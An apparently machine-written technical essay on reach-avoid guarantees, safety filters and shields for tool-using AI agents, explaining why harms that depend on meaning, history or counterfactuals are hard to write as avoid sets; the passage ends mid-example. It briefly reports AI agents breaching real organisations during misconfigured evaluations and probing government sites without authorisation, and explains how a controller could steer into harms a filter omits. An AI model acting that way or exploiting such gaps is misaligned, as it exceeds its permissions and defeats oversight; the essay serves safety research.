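# Avoid sets for open-world AI agents: specifying harms that depend on meaning rather than position

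## Reach-avoid guarantees and the avoid set they assume

A reach-avoid problem is the task of steering a system into a set of desired states while keeping it out of a set of forbidden ones. For example, an aircraft has to reach the runway without coming too near another aircraft, and a robot arm has to reach a cup without hitting the shelf. Control engineers study such problems for vehicles, aircraft and robots, and computer scientists who verify programs study closely related ones. The methods are attractive because they cover every state in the model and determine which ones allow a safe course of action, whereas a tester can report only that no failure occurred in, say, ten thousand trials.

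The avoid set is the set of forbidden states, also called the failure set or the unsafe set. The computation takes this set as an input, so it has to be specified beforehand. For a robot among obstacles, an engineer can write it down from a floor plan. Researchers now want the same kind of assurance for AI systems that send email, move money and edit files. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argued for carrying the methods over, but also pointed out that some of the constraints are hard to specify exhaustively by hand.

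### States, actions and margins

The *state* lists everything about the system at one moment that affects what can happen next. An *action* is the input a controller picks at that moment. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and a *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state. The goal set and the avoid set are both sets of states.

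An avoid set is a region of state space, and position may be only part of the state. The running example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is a small car on a race track, whose state consists of its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. The avoid set contains every state in which the car is off the track, its speed is outside 0.1 to 1.5 m/s, or it turns too fast. A car in the centre of the track at 1.6 m/s is therefore in the avoid set.

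To compute with the avoid set, engineers encode it in a *margin function* $\ell(s)$, which is negative inside the set and zero or positive outside. They usually choose the signed distance to the set's boundary. Only the sign determines which states are forbidden, so a function that returned +1 or −1 would describe the same set. The distance also ranks the permitted states by how close they are to the avoid set.

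### The safety value function

A positive margin means only that nothing has gone wrong yet. The *safety value function* looks ahead:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Running a policy $\pi$ forward from $s$ gives a smallest margin over time, and $V(s)$ is the largest value of that minimum that any policy can achieve. If $V(s)$ is zero or more, some policy keeps the system out of the avoid set forever, and if it is negative, no policy does. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good stretch can offset a bad moment. Because $V(s)$ uses the minimum over time instead, nothing that happens later can offset a single entry into the avoid set.

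Searching over all policies and all future times directly would be hopeless. Fortunately $V$ satisfies a condition that involves only one step, the undiscounted safety Bellman equation, which Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, write as:

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\}$$

The worst margin on the whole journey is either the margin now or the worst margin on the rest of the journey, whichever is smaller. The first term in the braces is the margin now. The second is the value of the next state when the controller picks the action that leaves it best placed. To solve the equation one can begin with $V = \ell$ and apply the right-hand side over and over; after $k$ passes $V$ holds the worst unavoidable margin within the next $k$ steps, and it can only fall from pass to pass. The starting point matters, because the equation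 alone does not single out the right answer. Any constant lower than the lowest margin also satisfies it. (Learned versions, which come later, add a discount factor that restores a unique solution.)

Now for some numbers. A car drives straight at a wall, with no room to swerve, and its brakes can take off 5 m/s of speed each second. The state is the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$, and the margin is simply $d$, counted as negative beyond the face of the wall. Stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2 \times 5)$ metres, so at 20 m/s the car needs 400/10 = 40 m. The safest policy is to brake fully at once, which gives

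$$V(d, v) = d - v^2/10$$

At 60 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the value is 20 because the car can stop with 20 m to spare. At 30 m and the same speed, the margin is still +30, but the value is −10, and the car will hit the wall at 10 m/s even under full braking. Every state at that speed less than 40 m from the wall leads to a collision, even though none of these states is itself a collision.

These states and the avoid set itself form the *backward reachable tube*, which Tabbara and colleagues call the backward reachable set. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes it as the set from which failure follows "despite the best admissible control efforts". The tube's size depends on speed as well as on the wall. It reaches back 10 m at 10 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. Wang and colleagues show the same effect on their race track, where the safe region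 shrinks inward from the edges as the car goes faster.

We can check the Bellman equation using one-second steps. If the car starts at 60 m and 20 m/s, a second of full braking leaves it at 42.5 m and 15 m/s, where the value is 42.5 − 22.5 = 20. A second of coasting leaves it at 40 m and 20 m/s, with value 0. A second of accelerating at 2 m/s² leaves it at 39 m and 22 m/s, with value −9.4. Braking gives the highest value, 20. The smaller of that and the current distance, 60, is 20, which matches the starting value.

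If another driver or a gust of wind can interfere, the tube grows to include every state from which the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) defines the tube this way. $V$ covers only the "avoid" half of the problem, so a parked car counts as safe even though it never reaches its destination. The full reach-avoid problem is to find the states from which the controller can reach the goal set without entering the avoid set on the way.

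These guarantees require a lot of computation. The classical method lays a grid over the state space. With 100 grid values for each state variable, the car and wall need 10,000 cells and the five-variable race car needs ten billion. Classical solvers are therefore limited to small systems, and researchers use learned approximations for larger ones, giving up exactness.

### Filters and shields

A *safety filter* uses $V$ while the system runs. Wang and colleagues describe three parts: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when an action fails the check. In the simplest filter, the monitor computes the value of the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that value is zero or more, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback policy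 chooses the action with the highest value.

In the braking example, the filter would let the driver coast for a second from 60 m, since the next value is exactly 0, and would then require full braking. It would not let the driver accelerate. Its safety follows by induction, because every step it permits ends in a state with non-negative value, from which a safe action exists by definition, so the next step can be safe too. This holds only if the system starts outside the tube; a filter switched on at 30 m can only make the crash less severe. It holds for any driver, whether expert, drunk or a neural network. But a driver who keeps pushing toward the boundary makes the filter switch back and forth, and the ride becomes jerky.

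The fallback deserves more attention than it usually gets in AI safety. A *guardrail*, AI engineers' term for any run-time check on a model's inputs, outputs or actions, often just blocks what it flags. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that refusing is itself an action with consequences. If a car is heading fast toward an obstacle, a system that declines to steer it causes the accident.

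A filter that lists the permitted actions for each state is usually called a *shield*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) placed the shield either before the learning agent, which then chooses from a list of safe actions, or after it, where the shield corrects unsafe choices. Their method needs only a coarse model of the environment, provided that the model is cautious and includes everything the real environment can do.

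### When outcomes are random

When an action can have several outcomes, a classical shield blocks it if there is any chance, however small, that it will lead to the avoid set. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a shield may block most actions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state.) The alternative is to bound the probability of entering the avoid set within $T$ steps.

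Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, compute the worst case of that chance by working backward. Write $R_k(s)$ for the risk with $k$ steps left. With no steps left it is 1 inside the avoid set and 0 outside. An entry into the avoid set is permanent in their model, so the risk there stays at 1. Elsewhere

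$$R_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, R_{k-1}(s')$$

where $D(s)$ is the shield's list of permitted actions and $P$ gives the probability of each next state. High numbers are now bad, and the maximum has changed its meaning. In $V$ it stood for the best effort of a safety policy. Here it stands for the most dangerous controller that still obeys the shield, so that the bound holds for all the others. The horizon matters a good deal: an agent that runs a 1% risk at each of 20 steps has about an 18% chance of harm by the end.

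With the goal added back, the problem is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal before the avoid set, while keeping the probability of ever entering the avoid set within a cap. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem and shows that the obvious kind of policy, which acts with the same probabilities at every step, can do very badly. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success and a 5% chance of disaster, and otherwise changes nothing, and that the cap on disaster is 25%. A policy that makes an attempt with some fixed, nonzero probability at each step will eventually end in disaster half the time, so the only policy of this kind that stays within the cap never makes an attempt. A policy that tosses a fair coin once at the start, and then either keeps trying until it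 reaches success or disaster or never tries at all, succeeds with probability 25% and stays within the cap.

Shields have a related problem. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep every controller under a cap on the probability of failure and leave alone every controller already within that cap. In their example, two risky actions lie on separate branches of the future. A controller that would take only one of them is acceptable, but one that would take both is certain to fail. The shield observes only the branch that occurs, so it has to forbid one of the actions in advance, which also blocks a controller that would have taken only that action and was within the cap.

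### A language model as the controller

A *tool-using agent* is a language model placed in a loop with other software. The model reads the task and the record so far, then writes a request, known as a tool call, to do something such as open a file, send a message or pay an invoice. The surrounding program carries out the call and adds the result to the record, and the model writes the next call. Baheri and Wei treat this as a feedback controller (the model) attached to a plant (the system being controlled). Because the controller is opaque and its owner will replace it within months, they certify the shield for any controller that obeys it and do not analyse the model itself. Their shield always permits one action, HALT, which ends the episode and hands control to a person.

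The rest of the vocabulary also applies, at least when the harm is a quantity. Pandya and colleagues describe a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The avoid set is every state with a balance below that threshold, and the margin is the balance minus the threshold. The counterpart to stopping distance is a commitment that the assistant can't immediately undo. Suppose the balance is $500 above the threshold, income just covers expenses, and the assistant signs a contract for $60 a month that nobody can cancel for a year. The margin falls below zero in the ninth month, but the value is −220 as soon as the assistant signs. A filter that checked only the current balance would have allowed the contract.

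### What the guarantee takes as given

Every guarantee of this kind depends on its inputs. Bajcsy and Fisac borrow the engineering term *operational design domain* for the conditions and behavioural assumptions under which a system can be expected to operate safely. Baheri and Wei allow one model to replace another as long as the environment, the interface, the permissions, the predicates that describe the state and the notion of harm stay the same. The reach-avoid guarantee above depends on the dynamics, the state estimate and the avoid set, and the car example shows the effect of an error in each.

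The guarantee depends on the assumed dynamics. On a wet road, the brakes may slow the car at only 2.5 m/s². The filter still does not brake until the car is 40 m from the wall, so the car hits it at about 14 m/s. Heck and colleagues therefore describe a shield's decisions as safe "within the assumed model".

An error in the state estimate causes a different failure. If the distance sensor reads 5 m too long, braking starts at 35 m and the impact comes at about 7 m/s. Software agents are prone to such errors because, as Pandya and colleagues stress, they never have perfect access to the true state and work from a textual description such as a page's HTML. A filter that runs on a neural network's internal summary of its observations has the same weakness. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) concede that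 their robot is guaranteed only to try its hardest to avoid failure in its own representation of the world.

Finally, suppose the brakes and the sensor are perfect, but the avoid set omits a person standing on a crossing 10 m in front of the wall. The filter brakes at 40 m, and the car passes over the crossing at 10 m/s and stops exactly at the wall. A brake test would have exposed the wet road, and a tape measure the faulty sensor, because in both cases the car ends up somewhere other than the computation predicted. Neither test would expose the omission here, because the car moves exactly as predicted.

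## Why a software agent's harms are hard to write as a set of states

Once someone points out that the person on the crossing was left out, an engineer can easily fix the omission by marking the crossing on the map and running the computation again. But many of the things people want a software agent to avoid can't be marked on a map. An agent that deletes a folder or pays a supplier $300 may be doing exactly what its user asked, or something seriously wrong, and we can't tell which from the folder name or the amount. A *semantic harm* is one that people identify by what an event means (it was unauthorised, private or deceptive) rather than by a measured position or quantity.

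Roboticists have met the same problem. *Initiation Safety* (2026) points out that a robot can avoid every collision and still do harm by greeting or reaching toward someone at a bad time, such as when they are on the phone. The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* separates whether a robot complies with physical constraints from whether its decisions are appropriate in context. An obstacle map helps only with the physical constraints.

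### The deciding fact may be missing from the state

Suppose an assistant at a clinic calls `send_email` to send a patient's test results to the patient's sister. This is routine if the patient agreed and a breach of privacy if not. The recipient, text and attachment are the same in both cases, so if the state records only those, both cases are one state $s$. The margin $\ell(s)$ has one sign there, and a filter must either allow both emails or block both. If 30 of every 1,000 such emails lack consent, allowing them all produces 30 breaches and blocking them all stops 970 proper messages, however accurately $V$ is computed.

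The obvious fix is to add a *predicate*, a yes-or-no fact about the system, such as "the patient has agreed to this disclosure". The avoid set is then easy to define as every state in which the agent has sent the results and the predicate is false, but it is hard to determine whether the predicate is true. A mail system has no sensor for consent like the one a car uses to measure its distance to a wall. The agent may have a form from last year, or a message in which the sister claims that the patient doesn't mind.

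Asking the model how sure it is does not settle the matter either. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from noisy tools and a changing environment, and that introspection on the model cannot estimate this part. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

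Two incidents from 2026 show which facts an avoid set would have needed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Models in such evaluations are assigned to break into practice machines, so the avoid set would have needed to record whether each target was real and in scope. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites. For the OpenAI agent on the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, the avoid set would have needed to record whether the agent was authorised to use the portal. A server may answer an agent's request even if nobody has allowed the agent to use it.

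### Harm may depend on what came before

An agent's job requires it to call `read_file` on the payroll spreadsheet and later to call `post_message` to put a summary of its work in a public channel. Neither call is harmful by itself, but together they may publish everyone's salary. An avoid set defined only over the latest call would not capture this harm.

Some harms build up over many more steps. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes conversations that go wrong even though every turn is acceptable. In its mildest case, small talk, language models told to chat casually drifted back toward giving information and assistance, and their answers grew longer and less focused on the person. The same slow drift would matter much more in a tutor or a mental-health assistant. *Affective AI Safety* (2026)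 treats the harms of a single turn, of several turns and of long use as different in kind, because the timescale affects both what counts as a harm and whether the person can notice it. For the same reason, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that users be able to report a harmful sequence without identifying one offending sentence.

How often this happens is uncertain. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) collects press and legal reports of harm after weeks of chatbot use, but cautions that they do not establish causation. In one case, operators suspended an eating-disorder support chatbot after users reported that it repeatedly gave advice about weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. Most of that advice would be ordinary on a general fitness site.

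When an agent keeps a memory, a conversation can lead to harm long after it ends. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how ordinary conversations can gradually corrupt an agent's stored instructions, user profile and default tool settings. For example, a user in a hurry might tell the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent might store this as a general rule. The agent would pass a test for immediate harm that day, even if the rule led it to delete something without confirmation three weeks later.

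Including the history in the state fully solves these problems mathematically. Ramnauth and colleagues define the state this way, with the dialogue so far, the condition of the tools and any other accumulated context. "The agent has published salaries" then describes a set of states again, and the definitions of $V$ and the backward reachable tube apply unchanged. But the state space becomes very large. If an agent picks one of 20 calls at each step, there are more than $10^{65}$ different sequences of 50 calls, even without counting the different replies the tools could give.

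The state doesn't need to include all of that history. In the payroll example, adding one predicate ("the agent has read the payroll file") is enough to catch the risky combination, and it only doubles the number of states. But someone has to know which part of the history to record, and that is much less clear for the demoralising tutor.

### Harm may depend on what would otherwise have happened

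People often judge harm by comparison. On philosophers' counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*, and their first example shows why a record of outcomes is not enough to identify harm. Half the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80 of 100 patients survive. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while 10 of the 20 patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it.

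Their definition compares the action taken, $a$, with a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. In context $x$ and with actual outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\ \max\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

where $U$ is the person's utility and $y^*$ runs over the outcomes that the default might have produced instead. The maximum with zero means that only losses count. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefit, which counts only gains, is 0.3 and 0.4. The net gain is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximises expected survival is indifferent between them.

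Their other example is closer to a tool-using agent. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises expected return scales the investment by 20, so a $100 loss would become a $2,000 loss. An assistant that also penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, however large the penalty, and if the penalty is large enough it cancels the investment. Its objective doesn't distinguish losses the assistant causes from market swings that would have happened anyway.

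Richens and colleagues then prove a general result about objectives that score only the action, the context and the outcome. For any such objective, there is some change in the environment after which maximising it can lead to needless harm, meaning that another action would have been at least as good for the user and less harmful. The theorem applies only when the user cares about outcomes and not just the choice of action. It proves that such a change exists but not how common such changes are, so it is weaker evidence of danger in practice than it may sound. Still, an avoid set over ordinary states has the same limitation, because it too classifies what happened without considering what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

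In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a default *utility* instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they switch the action to the alternative while holding some other facts as they actually were. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without the heart attack shows no harm. But if we remove the heart attack and hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives, so the heart attack counts as a harm. The same reasoning applies to an agent that deletes a shared folder an hour before a faulty clean-up script would have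 deleted it.

The default utility is meant to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. A customer who doesn't tip leaves a waiter worse off than he could expect to be in America, but not in a country without tipping. Likewise, an agent that books a flight without using the traveller's voucher harms the traveller if the company promises in its policy to use vouchers, and otherwise only fails to do a favour. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and they regard the room for disagreement as an advantage.

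The two definitions give different results when a correct action turns out badly. Suppose company policy requires an agent to install security updates, and one update breaks the payroll system. If following policy is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm because the agent took that action. Beckers and colleagues object to this result in the case of a doctor who properly prescribes a drug that sets off a rare allergic reaction, because the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and requires too much computation except in small models. Whoever writes the avoid set for the update tool has to choose between these results, because the set must either include or exclude the broken payroll system.

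A baseline can go into the state just as history can. Let the computation carry two copies of the world, the real one and the one that the default would have produced, and give both the same chance events $\xi_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t), \qquad s'_{t+1} = f(s'_t, \bar a_t, \xi_t)$$

The avoid set is then every pair $(s, s')$ in which the person is worse off in $s$ than in $s'$. Using pairs squares the number of states. Ten predicates give 1,024 states and about a million pairs, and the race car's ten billion grid cells become $10^{20}$ pairs. A worse problem is that nobody can observe the second state, $s'$. Trial data show 80% survival for both treatments however many patients take part, and only a causal model of who would have recovered anyway can separate them. Beckers and colleagues' test also requires choosing which facts to hold fixed, and 20 candidate facts give about a million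 choices for each alternative action. They concede that the general problem is intractable but expect the models people use in practice to be small. That may be right for a lawsuit about one crash, but it is less likely for an agent with access to a company's files and accounts.

### There may be no distance to the harm

A car's distance to a wall shrinks before it hits the wall, but no comparable distance shrinks before an agent emails a patient's results to the wrong person. Every state before the `send_email` call is permitted, and the state right after it is in the avoid set. A margin of +1 before the call and −1 after it would describe the set exactly but give no warning.

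There is some comfort in this, because an agent has no momentum. As long as it can decline to send, every state before the call is safe, and for this harm the backward reachable tube contains nothing beyond the avoid set itself. The calculation that made the car brake 40 m early therefore has nothing to add. Everything depends on recognising one bad call when it comes. (The calculation matters again when an agent sets something in motion. If it creates a rule on Monday that forwards all mail to an outside address, the leak on Tuesday needs no further call.)

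Without a distance, engineers also lose the usual protection against measurement error. If the car's sensor may be wrong by 5 m, an engineer can subtract 5 m from the measured distance, and the car will brake a little early. The engineer can't make a similar adjustment for uncertainty about whether the patient agreed.

Designers can substitute a score for the distance to a boundary. In an example from Ramnauth and colleagues, a system estimates how frustrated a user is and rates the empathy of each proposed reply from 0 to 1, with a minimum of 0.50 when frustration is high. A reply that scores 0.21 misses the minimum by 0.29, and one that scores 0.47 misses it by 0.03. Ramnauth and colleagues call this shortfall an operational proxy for the distance, and it lets the system treat a near miss differently from a bad failure. But the shortfall only reflects how a scoring model rated a sentence,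 not how much more the user can tolerate.

Ramnauth and colleagues also imagine a tutor whose recent harshness adds up to a number $n_t$, with a limit $n_{\max}$ and a margin $n_{\max} - n_t$. Each blunt correction reduces the margin a little, so the tutor can become gentler before it reaches the limit. A harm that accumulates may therefore give more warning than a single disclosure, if the total tracks the effect on the student.

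### The list of harms stays open

Suppose someone has done all the work above for an agent that can read files and send email. The owner then adds a tool, `create_link`, that makes a file available to anyone with the web address. The old state has no entry for whether a link is public. If the owner adds one but keeps the old avoid set, $\ell$ does not depend on the new entry, so a state with a public link to the medical records counts as safe whenever the same state without the link did. The filter still guarantees that the agent stays out of the old avoid set, but that set does not cover the harms the new tool makes possible.

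The work of updating the set grows quickly. If a tool adds three predicates to a state that had ten, the number of states goes from 1,024 to 8,192, and someone has to decide about the 7,168 new ones. Harms that come from combinations, like the payroll example, add more work. Ten tools can follow one another in 90 ordered pairs, and an eleventh tool adds 20. The cautious alternative is to forbid every outcome that nobody has reviewed, which makes the set complete but makes a new tool useless until someone reviews its outcomes. Pandya and colleagues' guardrail has a similar limit. They compute it for one fixed specification and need a simulator that reports harmful outcomes reliably, which they acknowledge is still an open challenge for many kinds of agent.

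A new option can change how an existing action is judged. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car avoids a stationary car by steering into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, but less than the collision would have. The manufacturer gave the car two options, to do nothing or to hit the fence, and on that model the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. With alerting as a third option, hitting the fence becomes what Beckers and colleagues call a strict harm, because a better alternative existed. Similarly, if a software agent can only delete old files permanently or let a server crash, deleting them does harm but prevents something worse. Once someone installs an archive tool, the same deletion becomes a strict harm, because the agent could have archived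 the files instead.

### Harms with an exact definition

A sceptic can fairly object that this section concentrates on harms that are hard to define. Many software harms have exact definitions, and in some respects the state of a software system is easier to measure than the state of a road. A bank stores the balance to the cent and a server records which keys their owner has revoked, while a car has to estimate distances using noisy signals. Pandya and colleagues deliberately define failure by outcomes and not by the agent's words, so that nobody has to interpret text to decide whether a failure occurred.

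One of their tasks has the same structure as the braking example. A shopping agent must bring a cart under the user's $50 budget before checkout, and it has time to remove at most five items. The margin is the budget minus the cart total. If the cart holds $120 of goods and the five most expensive items total $60, the cart will still be at least $10 over budget at checkout, so failure is unavoidable from the start, as it was for the car at 30 m.

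Whether a harm has an exact definition and whether it gives warning are separate questions:

| Harm | Deciding fact | Can software read the fact exactly? | Is there a distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart over budget at checkout | Budget minus cart total | Yes | Yes, in dollars |
| Monthly spending over a cap | Running total of payments | Yes | Yes, in dollars |
| Use of a revoked key | Entry in the access list | Yes | No |
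| Test results sent without consent | Whether the patient agreed | Only if someone recorded it correctly | No |
| Tutor discourages a student | Effect of many turns on the student | No | Only a score |

For a large and useful class of harms, an engineer can write the avoid set much as for a robot. This can work even when the harm depends on earlier actions. A limit of $500 per payment does not stop three payments of $400 to the same supplier, but a monthly cap does, and it adds only one number to the state, the total paid so far that month.

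Exact checks often cover only some of what people care about in a single call. When an agent calls `pay_invoice`, software can check the amount against the cap and the supplier against a list of approved accounts. These checks don't establish whether the supplier delivered the goods or whether the manager who approved the payment understood what it was for, because both depend on events outside the payment system. An agent that pays a $200 invoice for goods that never arrived can pass both checks.

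## How an error in the avoid set changes the guarantee

The agent that pays for missing goods never enters its avoid set. The harm comes from a *specification error*, a difference between the avoid set used in the computation and the outcomes people want to avoid. Let $F$ be the true avoid set and $\hat F$ the estimate used in the computation. A filter's guarantee always applies to $\hat F$, and how much of it carries over to $F$ depends on how the two sets differ. To isolate the effect of that difference, suppose for now that the dynamics and the state estimate are exact.

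### When the estimate contains the true set

If every state in $F$ is also in $\hat F$, a run that never enters $\hat F$ never enters $F$, so the guarantee holds in full for $F$. The engineer only has to be sure that $\hat F$ covers $F$, without knowing $F$ exactly. An owner who is unsure which of several candidate sets is right can use their union, as long as together they cover $F$.

Enlarging the avoid set leaves the agent less freedom to act. If the clinic puts every email of test results to a relative into $\hat F$, it prevents the 30 breaches in the earlier example but also blocks the 970 proper messages. A larger avoid set also has a larger backward reachable tube, so the filter may intervene earlier as well as more often.

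If the estimated avoid set $\hat F$ grows large enough, no action counts as safe. A car 45 m from a wall at 20 m/s can stop with 5 m to spare. If a cautious engineer adds the last 10 m before the wall to the avoid set, the value of the same state becomes −5, and failure is unavoidable according to the computation. The containment argument then guarantees nothing, because it applies only to runs that can stay out of $\hat F$. In this case the fallback policy still brakes fully, and the car stops in time.

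A software agent may have no safe action. Suppose the clinic's owner also adds missed deadlines to the avoid set $\hat F$, and the sister is the only contact on file for an urgent result. Sending and waiting then both lead into $\hat F$, and if the margin can only be +1 or −1, both have value −1. The fallback policy has no basis for choosing to send, even if the patient has agreed to the disclosure.

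Robot experiments show how much a more cautious filter can interfere with the task. In a simulated task from Nakamura and colleagues, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. One filter they tested, SQRL, blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Halving the threshold reduced the number of runs with a toppled block from 14 to 11 out of 50, but raised the number of unfinished runs from 2 to 35. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a similar pattern with a filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. It had the fewest failures under disturbed conditions, but the robot often stalled. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that tightens its constraints and confines its backup plan to places where the model's error is small. These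 restrictions can leave the filter with no acceptable plan at the start, and the engineer then has to adjust the tightening or improve the model.

### When the estimate omits part of the true set

Let $M$ be the part of $F$ that is missing from $\hat F$. A run that enters $F$ must enter either $\hat F$ or $M$, so

$$P(\text{reach } F) \le P(\text{reach } \hat F) + P(\text{reach } M)$$

A shield may keep $P(\text{reach } \hat F)$ below 1%, but nothing in the computation limits $P(\text{reach } M)$. The recursion for $R_k$ starts the states in $M$ at a risk of 0, like any other permitted state, so a controller that goes straight to them can still have a computed risk of 0. For the car that drives over the crossing and stops at the wall, $P(\text{reach } \hat F)$ is 0 and $P(\text{reach } M)$ is 1.

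Even a small $M$ can weaken the guarantee substantially, because $P(\text{reach } M)$ depends on where the controller goes. One missing state among a million is enough if the controller's route passes through it. A certificate that covers every controller obeying the shield is especially vulnerable, because one of those controllers may steer toward $M$. If that controller can reach $M$ with certainty, no bound on $P(\text{reach } M)$ below 1 holds for all of them.

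### When the margin is off by a bounded amount

There is a better result when the margin is a measured quantity. Suppose the estimated margin $\hat\ell$ is within $e$ of the true margin $\ell$ at every state, and let $\hat V$ be the value function computed from $\hat\ell$. Then

$$\min_t \ell(s_t) - e \ \le\ \min_t \hat\ell(s_t) \ \le\ \min_t \ell(s_t) + e \quad \text{for every policy}$$

$$V(s) - e \ \le\ \hat V(s) \ \le\ V(s) + e$$

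The first line holds because changing every number in a list by at most $e$ changes the smallest by at most $e$. The second follows because the same is true of the largest number, and $V$ is the largest value over all policies.

If $\hat V(s) \ge e$, then $V(s) \ge 0$ and the state is truly safe. A filter that requires $\hat V \ge e$ always has a permitted action, because by the Bellman equation every state that meets this threshold has an action leading to another state that meets it. Using this threshold is equivalent to enlarging the avoid set to all states with $\hat\ell < e$. That larger set contains $F$, so the containment argument applies.

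This works for the shopping assistant described by Pandya and colleagues, which must keep its user's balance above the monthly cost of living. Suppose the estimate of that cost may be off by up to $200 either way and the balance otherwise stays level. If the estimated margin is $900, signing a one-year contract at $60 a month leaves $\hat V = 180$. An ordinary filter allows this although the true value could be −20, while a filter that requires an estimated margin of at least $200 blocks it.

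*HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) proves that, in continuous time, an error of at most $\epsilon$ in the margin shifts the value by at most $\epsilon$, however long the horizon. It also shows that an error of $\epsilon$ in the Hamiltonian, the rate at which the best available action can change the value, can shift the value by up to $T\epsilon$ over a horizon $T$. For example, over 30 seconds, an error of 0.1 in the margin shifts the value by at most 0.1, while an error of 0.1 per second in the Hamiltonian can shift it by up to 3. By this measure, a bounded specification error is milder than a bounded error in the dynamics.

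A useful error bound $e$ is hard to get because it has to cover every state. Suppose the margin is a yes-or-no label, +1 for harmless and −1 for harmful. If a single harmful state is labeled harmless, the two margins differ there by 2, so $e$ is 2 even if every other label is right. No value can exceed 1, so a filter that required a value of 2 would permit nothing.

Even a tiny error in the boundary's position has this effect. If a map puts a wall 1 cm from its true place, the signed distance is off by at most 1 cm, but the label is off by 2 for every state between the wall's mapped and true positions.

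Many learned avoid sets start from binary labels. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that a person can mark an image as a spill far more easily than rate how close each frame is to one. A classifier trained on these labels returns a number that jumps near the boundary and barely changes elsewhere. Nakamura and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the steepness of the value function grows in proportion to the steepness of the margin function. In their car simulation, a classifier-based margin gave all the sampled actions similarly high values, including those that a smoother margin showed to be riskier. Raising the threshold on such a function from 0 to 0.3 moves the boundary very little.

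Their remedy is a training penalty on steep slopes, which needs no further labels. Together with a wider mix of training data, it raised the share of runs in which a real robot arm finished its task safely from 38% to 80%. This is a large practical gain, but the penalty doesn't supply $e$, because a smooth function fitted to a wrong label can still be wrong at that state by an unknown amount. The thresholds in the earlier filter by Nakamura and colleagues, 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm, have the form of an $e$-margin, but the team set them by hand instead of deriving them from a bound on the classifier's error.

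### How a filter can steer an agent into the omitted part

No classifier is right at every state, so developers usually report its accuracy on logged data, but that figure can mislead. For example, a clinic's assistant sends patients' records to outside specialists. It can attach them to an ordinary email, put them on a public link, or use a secure portal. The clinic forbids the first two, and the portal takes longer. In a log of 1,000 episodes with ten states each, the assistant used email in 990 episodes and a public link in the other ten.

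The owner trains a classifier on this log. It labels every state correctly except one, "the records are on a public link", which it labels safe. That state occurs ten times among 10,000 logged states, so the classifier is right on 99.9% of them. Based on the log, a shield built on this classifier should cut harmful episodes from 1,000 to 10.

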